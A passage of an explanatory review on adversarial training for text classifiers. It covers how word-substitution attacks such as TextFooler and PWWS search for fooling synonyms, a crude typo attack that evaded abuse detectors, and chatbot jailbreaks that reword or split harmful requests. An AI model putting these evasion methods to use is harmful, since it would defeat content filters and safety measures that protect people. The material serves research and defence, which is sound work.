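# Does adversarial training protect language models against malicious text?

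## How text attacks and adversarial training work

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, a program alters the model's inputs in ways likely to cause mistakes, and the model learns to give the correct output anyway. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, whose answers can change when a picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) were the first to apply it to text, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*.

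Text models have the same weakness, and with text anyone can read the change. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" was changed to "spotless", it rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence. The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model gets it wrong although a person would still judge it as before. Spammers and people who post abuse have reason to look for such wordings. Whether adversarial training protects a model against them depends on how the attacker searches, which altered inputs the training used, and how the model gets from a sentence to an answer.

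### From a sentence to a decision

A classifier must first turn text into numbers. It splits the text into words or pieces of words and replaces each one with a list of numbers, called an embedding, from a table that covers the whole vocabulary. Miyato and colleagues used embeddings of 256 numbers for film reviews, so a twenty-word sentence became 5,120 numbers. Each embedding can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and words used in similar ways tend to be close together, even if their meanings differ. In a model without adversarial training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since both adjectives go with the same nouns.

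*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the rest of the computation into three stages. First, a neural network condenses the embeddings into a single list of numbers $h$ that represents the whole text. A linear layer then computes one score per class, $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ contain numbers learned in training. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model picks the class with the highest probability. For instance, scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

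A decision region is the set of all inputs that get the same answer. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs for which the model gives both classes equal probability. In terms of the representation $h$, the boundary between classes $m$ and $n$ is part of the flat surface $(w_m - w_n)\cdot h + (b_m - b_n) = 0$, where $w_m$ and $w_n$ are the rows of $W$ for those classes. But attacks and adversarial training change the input, and a whole neural network computes $h$ from that input. Karimi and colleagues describe the regions in input space as highly non-convex. A text may be far from the boundary in most directions and very close to it in one.

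Infinitely many points between the embeddings of "perfect" and "spotless" correspond to no word. These points also belong to decision regions, and a training program with access to the embeddings can reach them, although nobody can do so by typing.

The idea of decision regions also applies to models that generate text. Such a model classifies when it chooses each next word from its vocabulary, and one can also treat every possible reply as a separate class. Liang and colleagues calculate that Qwen-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, would then have about $10^{169,790}$ decision regions. Most research on word-choice attacks used classifiers with only a few classes, where the idea is easier to apply.

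### How a word-substitution attack searches

An attacker could also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, gives the usual reasons for focusing on word swaps: spell-checkers catch most typos, and automatic rewriting has a low success rate and tends to lose the original meaning.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, give each word $w_i$ a set $S(w_i)$ of permitted replacements. They define a text's perturbation set as every version that can be made by keeping or replacing each word. A 20-word text with eight replacements per word has $9^{20}$ versions, about 12 quintillion, so an attack has to search for a successful one without trying them all.

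The usual shortcut requires only the ability to submit texts and read the model's scores. The attack program first ranks the words by influence, deleting or masking each one in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. Starting with the most influential word, it fetches candidate replacements, discards those that fail a check on grammar or meaning, and submits the text with each remaining candidate in place. If a replacement changes the model's answer, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the program keeps the replacement that lowered the correct class's score the most and moves to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words or reaches a limit on similarity to the original, the share of words changed, or the number of queries.

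This is a greedy search, which never reverses a choice and so can miss combinations of changes that work only together. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the promising ones. In the best case, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an established attack, reduced it to 27.6%. But the genetic algorithm also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and did not require altered texts to keep the original meaning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the better search and how much from the looser rules.

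Three greedy attacks recur throughout the research on defences, and the difference that matters most is where each gets its replacement words.

- PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It also swaps names for other names of the same kind, such as one place for another.
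- TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, takes the nearest neighbours in "counter-fitted" embeddings. These are word vectors adjusted so that a word's neighbours are its synonyms, which deals with the trouble over "good" and "bad".
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes the words that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, predicts for that position in that sentence.

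BERT's suggestions fit their context, but BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary. Researchers disagree about how often any of these attacks preserves the meaning of the original text.

These attacks worked on the models of their day. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on a BERT classifier for IMDB film reviews, a standard dataset. The attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack reduced the same kind of model's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. PWWS reduced an older type of network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 84.9% to 2.0%.

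Those results are old, but the attacks are still the standard tests. *RTD-Guard* used TextFooler and PWWS in 2026, and *WADBERT* (2026), on detecting malicious web requests, used TextFooler and BERT-Attack. One reason is convenience, since TextAttack, the software library by Morris and colleagues, includes ready-made versions of all three. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) cites the library's limited support for newer methods as a reason for using the older ones. Attacks with the same name can also differ between studies. When choosing the limits for its tests, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, ran both PWWS and TextFooler with words taken from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, an ordinary set of embeddings.

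### What adversarial training minimises

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the average loss. The loss measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, 0.7 if it was 50% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses. For a training set of $N$ examples it reads:

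$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_n\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_n+\delta_n,\,y_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th input, $y_n$ its correct label, $\delta_n$ the change added to that input, $\mathcal{S}$ the perturbation set, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The inner maximisation attacks the current model by finding, for each input, the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The sum divided by $N$ averages these worst losses over the training data, which stand in for all the inputs the model might receive. This average is the robust risk. The outer minimisation trains the model against the attack by finding the parameters that make the robust risk as small as possible.

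This form is attractive because it gives a guarantee. If the worst loss within $\mathcal{S}$ is small enough for an input, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can make the model misclassify it. However, the guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and it depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues argued that a good approximation is possible, because when they restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at very similar losses. That evidence comes from small pictures of digits and objects. Pictures also have a fairly natural choice of $\mathcal{S}$, which is all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount, whereas text has no such obvious choice.

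### One round of projected gradient descent on embeddings

A program can add a small number, such as 0.01, to a word's embedding but not to the word itself. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) therefore writes $X$ for the embeddings of a whole text and $f_\theta(X+\delta)$ for the model's output when those embeddings are shifted by $\delta$. The perturbation set contains every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in $\delta$. The shifted embeddings therefore lie in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original embeddings.

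The standard way to search this ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss; the loss itself goes up.) One round looks like this:

1. Take a small batch of training texts and look up their embeddings $X$. Set $\delta$ to a small random starting value.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta$, compute the loss against the correct label, and work backwards through the network to get the gradient $g$, which records how fast the loss would rise with each number in $\delta$.
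3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction of steepest increase, by adding $\alpha\, g/\|g\|_F$.
4. If $\delta$ now lies outside the ball, shrink it until its norm is exactly $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ steps in all.
6. Hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the loss on $X+\delta$ with the original correct label, and change the parameters $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers it.

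Suppose for simplicity that $\delta$ has two numbers and starts at zero, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. If the gradient is $(3, 4)$, its norm is 5, and the first step takes $\delta$ to $(0.18, 0.24)$. A second step in the same direction gives $(0.36, 0.48)$, whose norm of 0.6 exceeds $\epsilon$, so the projection scales it back to $(0.30, 0.40)$. The number and length of the steps also limit the search, because $K$ steps of length $\alpha$ can move $\delta$ at most $K\alpha$ from its starting point, however large $\epsilon$ is.

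This takes a lot of computation because each of the $K$ steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, whereas ordinary training needs only one of each per update. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it increases running time by about a factor of ten. Each backward pass can also produce the gradient for the parameters with little extra computation, so their own variant, FreeLB, averages these gradients over the $K$ steps and uses the average for a single update.

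Random noise would take much less computation, but it is a poor substitute. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient and hardly raises the loss. When Miyato and colleagues compared the two on film reviews, every version of adversarial training beat every version with random noise. They took only one step per round, straight to the edge of the ball. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because a model can make any fixed $\epsilon$ harmless by learning very large embeddings.

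### Three forms of adversarial training for text

The most common form of adversarial training shifts embeddings within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Its inventors, Miyato and colleagues, proposed it purely to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not offer it as protection, noting that a shifted embedding matches no word and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues also wanted better accuracy, but they remark that an adversary who can change embeddings is strictly stronger than one confined to real text, because it can make changes that no text could produce. This is true only if the real text lies inside the ball. The argument that such training misses malicious texts starts from replacement words whose embeddings lie outside the ball, farther than $\epsilon$ from the original.

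Another form fits the perturbation set to the words themselves. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, let the embedding of a word $x_i$ move anywhere within the region that its synonyms span, known as their convex hull:

$$\hat{v}(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}=1$$

The $s_{ij}$ are the $T$ permitted words at position $i$, including the original, $v$ maps a word to its embedding, and the weights $w_{ij}$ set each word's share of the mixture. For a word with two synonyms, the region is a triangle with the three embeddings at its corners. Dong and colleagues argue that this region fits the synonyms better than a ball or a box. A ball tends to either leave out some synonyms or include a lot of unrelated space. The smallest box around all the synonyms also contains useless space,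 which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The search for the worst case now adjusts the weights instead of $\delta$. Most mixtures are still not words, so Dong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single synonym. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) uses the same kind of region but starts the search from random mixtures within it. Both methods need a list of synonyms before training starts, and the attacker may well use a different one.

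The most literal form of adversarial training uses altered texts rather than altered embeddings. A program attacks the training data, and the model trains on the resulting sentences with their original labels. The program can generate the altered texts once, before training, or keep renewing them as the model changes, which is closer to the min-max formula. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, a 2021 paper, attacks part of the training data before each pass through it and gives the original and altered texts equal weight in the loss. Every altered text is one that an attacker could have typed. The drawback is that each search is slow and yields only one of the quintillions of texts in the perturbation set. The 2021 paper introduced a faster attack, A2T, which took about 6,000 seconds on a job that took TextFooler over 17,000.

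Training on altered texts can also reduce accuracy on unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues trained a small network on 3,000 sentences from film reviews. Without adversarial training, it classified 77.3% of unaltered test sentences correctly, but 2.2% after TextFooler attacked them. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under attack to 29.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences to 61.9%.

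### Measuring an attack

The 2.2% and 29.6% are accuracies under attack, meaning the share of all test texts that the model still gets right after an attack. Attack success rate, the other common measure, is the share of attempted attacks that make the model fail. The two measures have different denominators because an attack program skips texts that the model already gets wrong. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test texts correctly before an attack and 45 afterwards, its accuracy under attack is 45%. The attack succeeded in 45 of 90 attempts, so its success rate is 50%.

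Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank models differently. If a second model gets 60 texts right before the attack and 40 afterwards, the attack's success rate is only 33%, which looks better than the first model's 50%, but the second model still gets fewer texts right under attack. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training cut TextFooler's success rate from about 97% to 52%, partly because the trained model got fewer sentences right before the attack.

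Both figures also depend on what the attack was allowed to do. Li and colleagues found that earlier tests of defences were inconsistent about this, so they set four limits for every attack in their benchmark. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, as measured by another neural network. An attack could consider at most 50 candidate replacements per word, change at most 30% of the words in short news items and 10% in the longer film reviews, and query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text. On the news items, accuracy under attack kept falling as they allowed more candidates and levelled off only at around 50, so a defence would have looked better tested against ten candidates per word than against fifty.

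## What counts as a benign or a malicious change to a text

*MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls a change to a text malicious if an attacker makes it on purpose. It calls a shift of the embeddings within a small ball benign, because it takes such shifts to imitate natural variation. The two definitions use different criteria, since "benign" depends on where a change happens and how large it is, while "malicious" depends on who made it and why. A copy editor who replaces "film" with "movie" therefore makes neither kind of change, and an attacker with access to the embeddings could make a change that is both.

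### Place, selection and purpose

The labels "benign" and "malicious" conflate where someone changes a text, how they choose the change, and why they make it, although these vary independently.

A training program can change a text's embeddings directly, whereas everyone else has to change the words or letters.

Selection is random if it doesn't depend on the model, as when a program replaces a word with a randomly chosen synonym. It is a search if the model's mistakes influence the choice, whether through the gradient or by trial and error. A program that tries random typos on a spam filter until a message gets through is therefore doing a crude search.

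People alter texts for different purposes. A researcher attacking a film-review classifier wants only a wrong label. A spammer needs a wrong label only to get the advertisement through. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions wants the instructions, and there may be no label involved. A defender who alters training texts wants a better model.

Morris and colleagues built similar divisions into their software library, TextAttack. A transformation generates possible changes, a search method chooses among them, and a goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded. Constraints reject changes that alter the text too much. Whether real attackers face such constraints is disputed.

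### The original purpose of embedding perturbations

Before Miyato and colleagues applied adversarial training to text, researchers saw it as both a defence against malicious inputs and a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Miyato and colleagues used it only for regularisation. They wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

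Adversarial training works as regularisation because the model has to give the same answer for all embeddings close to those of each training text, so it cannot rely on their minute details. On IMDB film reviews, adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise on the same labelled reviews cut it only to 7.20%.

A variant called virtual adversarial training had a still lower error rate, 5.91%. It finds the shift that most changes the model's own output probabilities, then trains the model to keep them steady. This requires no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could add 50,000 unlabelled reviews to the 25,000 labelled ones. On a dataset of short review snippets, however, the variant raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled text had outweighed the few labelled sentences.

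The embeddings themselves also improved for the task: adversarial training pushed "bad" down to nineteenth place among the neighbours of "good".

Miyato and colleagues have fairly good reasons for not calling this training a defence. An attacker who downloads an openly available model can read its embeddings, but can submit only words to anyone else's copy of it. The training might still protect a model as a side effect, but they ran no word-swap attacks, so their results cannot show whether it does.

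### Why a random synonym is not an attack

MPAT trains on both kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues draw its "malicious" synonyms at random from WordNet, but they use the classifier's gradient to find its "benign" embedding shifts. If a change is malicious when it is chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, the two labels should be swapped.

"Natural" is also an odd description of the shifts, because ordinary writing doesn't contain shifted embeddings. Following the gradient also produces changes that would almost never occur by chance.

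Zhang and colleagues' usage makes sense if it describes where a change is made. Attackers have to work with words, so even a random synonym has the form of an attack. But a training text that imitates an attack in this way is better called an attack-style example, and "malicious text" is best kept for text that an attacker has chosen in order to make a model fail. Small shifts of the embeddings can still be called "benign perturbations", as long as readers don't take this to mean that the shifts are random or have mild effects.

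### Some hard cases

| Change | Place | Selection | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift in adversarial training | Embeddings | Search | A better model |
| Random synonym in MPAT | Words | Random | A better model |
| Synonym found by TextFooler | Words | Search | A wrong label |
| Accidental typo | Letters | Accident | None |
| Spammer's typo | Letters | Guesswork or trial and error | An advertisement delivered |
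| Harmful request in innocent wording | Words | Judgement or trial and error | Harmful content |
| Irrelevant sentence added to a web page | Words | Judgement or trial and error | Too high a relevance score |

Suppose someone types "discuont" by accident in an honest email and a spammer types it deliberately. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition that makes an input adversarial because an adversary supplied it, so only the spammer's typo qualifies. But if the two messages are otherwise identical, a spam filter receives the same letters and gives the same answer. The difference appears only over many messages, because accidental typos occur in all sorts of words, whereas spammers misspell the words that filters look for. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter whose designers noticed this habit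 and built the filter to withstand it. Knowing the spammer's purpose helps a defender predict which typos will appear, though it doesn't help in reading any single typo.

Much the same is true of synonyms. The model would make the same mistake whether TextFooler found "spotless" by search or a training program drew it at random, but the two procedures differ in how often they find such a word. If one in every 1,000 permitted versions of a review fools a classifier, a hundred random versions have only about a 10% chance of including one that does. A search guided by the classifier's scores does not have to rely on chance in this way. Training on random synonyms may therefore improve a model's average performance on altered texts without covering the worst ones.

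The reworded request is harder to classify. Someone asks a chatbot for help that it should refuse, in wording that sounds innocent. A person who saw through the wording would still refuse, so the chatbot makes a mistake if it complies. Yet the request may share almost no words with its blunt version, and its author may have succeeded on the first attempt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a version that is harder to defend against, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless questions. The chatbot is right to answer each question, so adversarial training has no wrong answer to correct, even though the attacker gets the harmful content.

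Search engines score web pages by their relevance to a query, and someone might add an irrelevant sentence to a page purely to raise its score. The added sentence slightly changes the page's meaning, and swapping words for synonyms could not produce it, but the page is no more relevant than before. A change in a model's output counts as an error only if the correct output stays the same, and preserving the text's meaning is just one way to ensure that.

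### What real attackers want

Researchers usually assume that an attacker makes subtle changes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes perturbations as too subtle for people to notice, and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, still defines text attacks as changes that preserve meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that subtlety can refer to appearance or to meaning. A reader may not notice a typo, while a synonym is visible but is supposed to preserve the meaning.

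Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that attackers have no reason to care how many changes a reader notices, provided the message survives. People who post abuse want to get it past the detection system and still convey it. They see only whether a post got through, not the model's scores, and they cannot make hundreds of attempts per message. The paper therefore ranks fooling the detector, preserving the malicious meaning, and limiting computation and queries above small changes and good grammar.

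They attribute the mismatch to confusion between the different uses of adversarial examples. Researchers use them to expose security problems, but also to evaluate models on unusual inputs, explain models' decisions and enlarge training sets. Of the eleven earlier attack papers in their survey, only three included a task like detecting fake news or hate speech. The rest used tasks such as rating film reviews, where it is hard to see why anyone would attack.

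To test their view, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, which adds crude typos and irrelevant words. They ran it against BERT classifiers on ten datasets, alongside established attacks restricted to using only the model's decisions. One of these, PWWS, replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" in one text. On abusive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per tweet. BERT-Attack succeeded 56.8% of the time with about 139 queries, and TextFooler 10.4%. Human judges scored how well the altered texts still conveyed the original abuse, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35.

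ROCKET's changes were obvious. The tweets averaged 14 words, and the attack changed or added over 1,000 characters per tweet on average. Any usual limit on the share of words changed would have ruled it out. A defence designed for word swaps, which detects replacements by their rarity and tries to undo them, restored 85% of TextFooler's successful alterations of the tweets but only 13% of ROCKET's. This defence is not a form of adversarial training.

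These results are better evidence of what an unskilled attacker could do than of what attackers actually do, because Chen and colleagues took their rules partly from real posts and practitioners' experience and partly from earlier papers and their own intuition. Crude methods also didn't work everywhere. On two collections of spam, no attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

Gilmer and colleagues had reached a similar view four years earlier, mostly from examples involving images, sound and software. They distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

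- The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers will put up with it.
- The attacker may supply any input that looks genuine.
- The attacker may supply any input that carries a certain kind of content, such as an advertisement.
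- The attacker may supply anything at all.

They looked for a real system where attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but did not find a compelling one. Most spammers belong in the fourth group because they can write a new message from scratch and don't have to stay close to an original.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue for the claim in their paper's title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI, and according to slides by Apruzzese they found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, though, because people are unlikely to report a message that slips past a spam filter as an incident.

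### The case for subtle edits

The convention is easier to defend as a rule for experiments than as a description of attackers. Researchers can't score an attack unless they know the correct answer for the altered text. If a program rewrites a positive review freely, the result may be negative, and a model that classifies it as negative is correct. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, raises this problem for sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. If the changes are small, researchers can keep the original label instead of asking people to judge thousands of texts. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and Chen and colleagues accept a limit on changes to training texts, where a wrong label would teach the model the wrong answer.

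Some attackers also have reason to be subtle. According to the 2019 survey, people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and broken syntax. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. A fake product review full of stray characters might get past a filter but fail to convince anyone.

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), common frameworks with predefined attack settings made earlier robustness results reliable and comparable. Rando and colleagues also think that well-defined problems are better for scientific understanding, and that researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones. But they accept that the old limit on how much an attack may change its input does not suit chatbots. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close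 to the original image, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would not fool the classifier. Some chatbot outputs are unacceptable whatever the input, so an attacker trying to produce them has no original to stay close to.

Researchers who studied small changes hoped that their solutions would generalise, but Gilmer and colleagues doubted that they do. They tested the best available defence for pictures of handwritten digits, a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against small changes to the pixels and that nobody had broken within that limit. Its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background freely and left the digits legible.

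An attacker who can make any change can also make subtle ones, so a model that fails against subtle edits is also unsafe against a freer attacker, provided that the attacker has as much information about the model as the test program does. Often the attacker has less. TextFooler normally uses the model's scores, but Chen and colleagues withheld them when they measured its 10.4% success rate on abusive tweets. They attributed the generally weak results of the older attacks partly to that restriction and partly to the security tasks themselves, on which the undefended classifiers were already more than 92% accurate.

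## The argument that benign training leaves malicious texts uncovered, and its first test

Adversarial training often does little against word-substitution attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because training with small shifts of the embeddings enlarges a model's decision regions, but mostly away from attackers' texts. They propose MPAT as a remedy and compare it with benign training, which uses only the small shifts.

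### Four premises

The argument relies on the idea of a semantic manifold. This is the set of all texts that mean the same as a given text, pictured as a surface in the space of embeddings. Ideally, the decision region around a film review would contain its entire semantic manifold, so that the model gave every rewording of the review the same label. Zhang and colleagues explain why benign training falls short of this in a diagram and a few scattered passages, which come to four premises:

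1. Training data are limited, so a model's decision regions are too tight to hold every text that means the same as a training text.
2. Benign training searches only a small ball around the embeddings of each training text.
3. Attackers' texts mean the same as the originals, but their embeddings lie outside that ball.
4. Training extends a decision region only near the examples it uses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that benign training leaves attackers' texts outside the regions that the model classifies correctly. The diagram shows an attacker's two altered versions of the same text. Benign training happens to produce a shifted input close to one version, so the decision region grows to include that version, but it produces nothing close to the other, which still fools the model. They therefore expect benign training to stop some attacks, but not enough of them.

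The ball is small because people choose a small radius. Zhang and colleagues say that people usually do this because a large shift may destroy the information an embedding holds about its word, and training may then fail to converge on a good model. The premise that the ball is small therefore describes common practice, and the argument might not apply to adversarial training with a larger ball.

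The other three premises are empirical. Successful word-substitution attacks are good evidence that decision regions miss many rewordings, if the altered texts keep their meaning, but weaker evidence that a shortage of data is the cause. Anyone with access to the embeddings could measure whether attackers' texts lie outside the ball, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any distances or measure how far the effect of a training example spreads.

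### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model represents a whole review by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its score for "positive" is $3a+4b$, its score for "negative" is always 0, and it picks the class with the higher score. A positive review at $(0.5, 0.25)$ scores $1.5+1=2.5$, so the model classifies it correctly.

The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to $(3,4)$, where it drops by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ for each unit of distance. A perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore lower it by at most 0.5, to 2.0. If benign training uses this radius, the model already classifies every input in the ball correctly. The highest loss in the ball is 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the original review, so training has little to correct.

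An attacker then swaps a word, which moves the review by $(-0.6,-0.4)$ to $(-0.1,-0.15)$. The score is now $-0.3-0.6=-0.9$, so the model classifies the review as negative, with a loss of 1.24. The move is about 0.72 long, more than seven times the radius of the ball.

So far this fits the argument. But suppose benign training halves both weights and adds a constant, making the score $1.5a+2b+1.25$. The original review still scores 2.5. The worst perturbation of length 0.1 lowers the score only to 2.25, so the new model has a smaller worst loss on this review than the old one. The review with the swapped word scores $-0.15-0.3+1.25=0.8$, so the new model also classifies that review correctly, even though the review lies far outside the ball and never appeared in training.

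This can happen because the worst score in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is the original score minus $\epsilon\|w\|$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Smaller weights raise the worst score inside the ball, but they also make the score change more slowly everywhere else. As a result, the new model can misclassify negative reviews. One at $(-0.4,-0.2)$ scored $-2.0$ under the old formula but scores $0.25$ under the new one, which wrongly makes it positive. If the training data include enough reviews like that, training will flatten the score less.

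### Whether the conclusion follows

The premise that training extends a region only near the examples it uses can be read in two ways. If it means that training has no effect beyond the ball, the conclusion follows, but the premise is implausible. A network uses the same parameters for every input, so an update made for one input can change its answers to many others. If the premise means only that training guarantees correct answers nowhere except near its examples, it is much more plausible. But then it shows only that benign training gives no guarantee against malicious texts, and such training might still stop most of them.

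Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, work out the modest version mathematically. They treat the data as a surface of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions. An attacker may take any point on the surface and move it by up to $\epsilon$, so the inputs within the attacker's reach form a tube around the surface. A robust model has to be right everywhere in the tube, but adversarial training guarantees this only in the balls around the $n$ training points. If $\epsilon$ is small enough relative to the bends in the surface, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most of the order of

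$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\epsilon^{k}}{V}\,n$$

where $V$ is the size of the surface (its area, if $k=2$). As the number of spare dimensions, $d-k$, grows, this share goes to zero. For a two-dimensional surface, going from 10 spare dimensions to 500 makes it fifty times smaller. The embeddings of even a short text contain thousands of numbers, so if texts lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions, the balls around them probably cover almost nothing.

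Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion is conditional. Adversarial examples will probably be easy to find if the model "behaves arbitrarily outside" the balls. Their earlier paper, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), makes a similar reservation. It argues that adversarial training can need far more data than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, but the comparison assumes that adversarial training guarantees nothing beyond correct answers inside the balls.

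One of their own experiments suggests that real networks do better than this. They trained networks to tell apart two parallel planes 2 units apart. The training points formed a grid on each plane, and the test points lay at the centres of the grid's squares, exactly 1 unit from the nearest training points. Balls of radius 1 around the training points are the largest that do not overlap between the planes. They only just reach the test points, so an attack that moved a test point straight towards the other plane would leave the balls immediately. Networks given standard adversarial training still scored 0.94 with 10 spare dimensions and 0.87 with 500, on a scale where 1 means perfect accuracy at every attack strength tested.

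Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own method, which searches the whole area closer to a given training point than to any other, scored 0.99 and 0.92. In this experiment, benign training protected well beyond the balls, but searching a larger area protected somewhat better.

Experiments on images give the strict premise more support. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. The attack tended to succeed more often on test images that were farther from their five nearest training images, measured in the network's own representation.

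They then reduced the contrast of handwritten digits by multiplying every pixel value by 0.7. The classifier still recognised 98.4% of them, but the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 82.5%, even though the attack was limited to proportionally smaller changes. Multiplying by 0.9 instead, with the attack's limit again reduced in proportion, raised the success rate to only 15.2%. So a change that doesn't harm ordinary accuracy can remove the protection.

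It is less clear that distance explains this. By the paper's measure, the digits with 30% less contrast were hardly farther from the training data than the originals. The result also may not carry over to text, because a change of contrast affects every pixel of a picture, while a word swap changes a few words completely.

### How MPAT trains a model

If benign training fails because it stays too close to the original text, an obvious remedy is to start the search from other texts with the same meaning. MPAT does this in each pass through the training data:

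1. A parser divides a text into its constituents, the nested phrases that make up a sentence. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "This movie make me feel good", one constituent is "This movie".
2. A paraphrasing model rewrites one constituent at a time, and the program puts the result back into the otherwise unchanged text. "This movie" might become "This film".
3. The program filters out clumsy results by their perplexity, which is a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It drops every version with a higher perplexity than the original.
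4. In each remaining version, the program picks 35% of the words at random and replaces them with random synonyms from WordNet.
5. It chooses one of the finished versions at random and trains on it in place of the original.
6. It adds a benign perturbation of radius 0.0005 to the embeddings of the chosen version. In three steps, it updates this perturbation to raise the loss and the model's parameters to lower it.

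There is also a penalty for representing the altered text differently from the original. With $x_n$ for the original text, $x'_n$ for the altered version and the other symbols as in ordinary adversarial training, the full objective is

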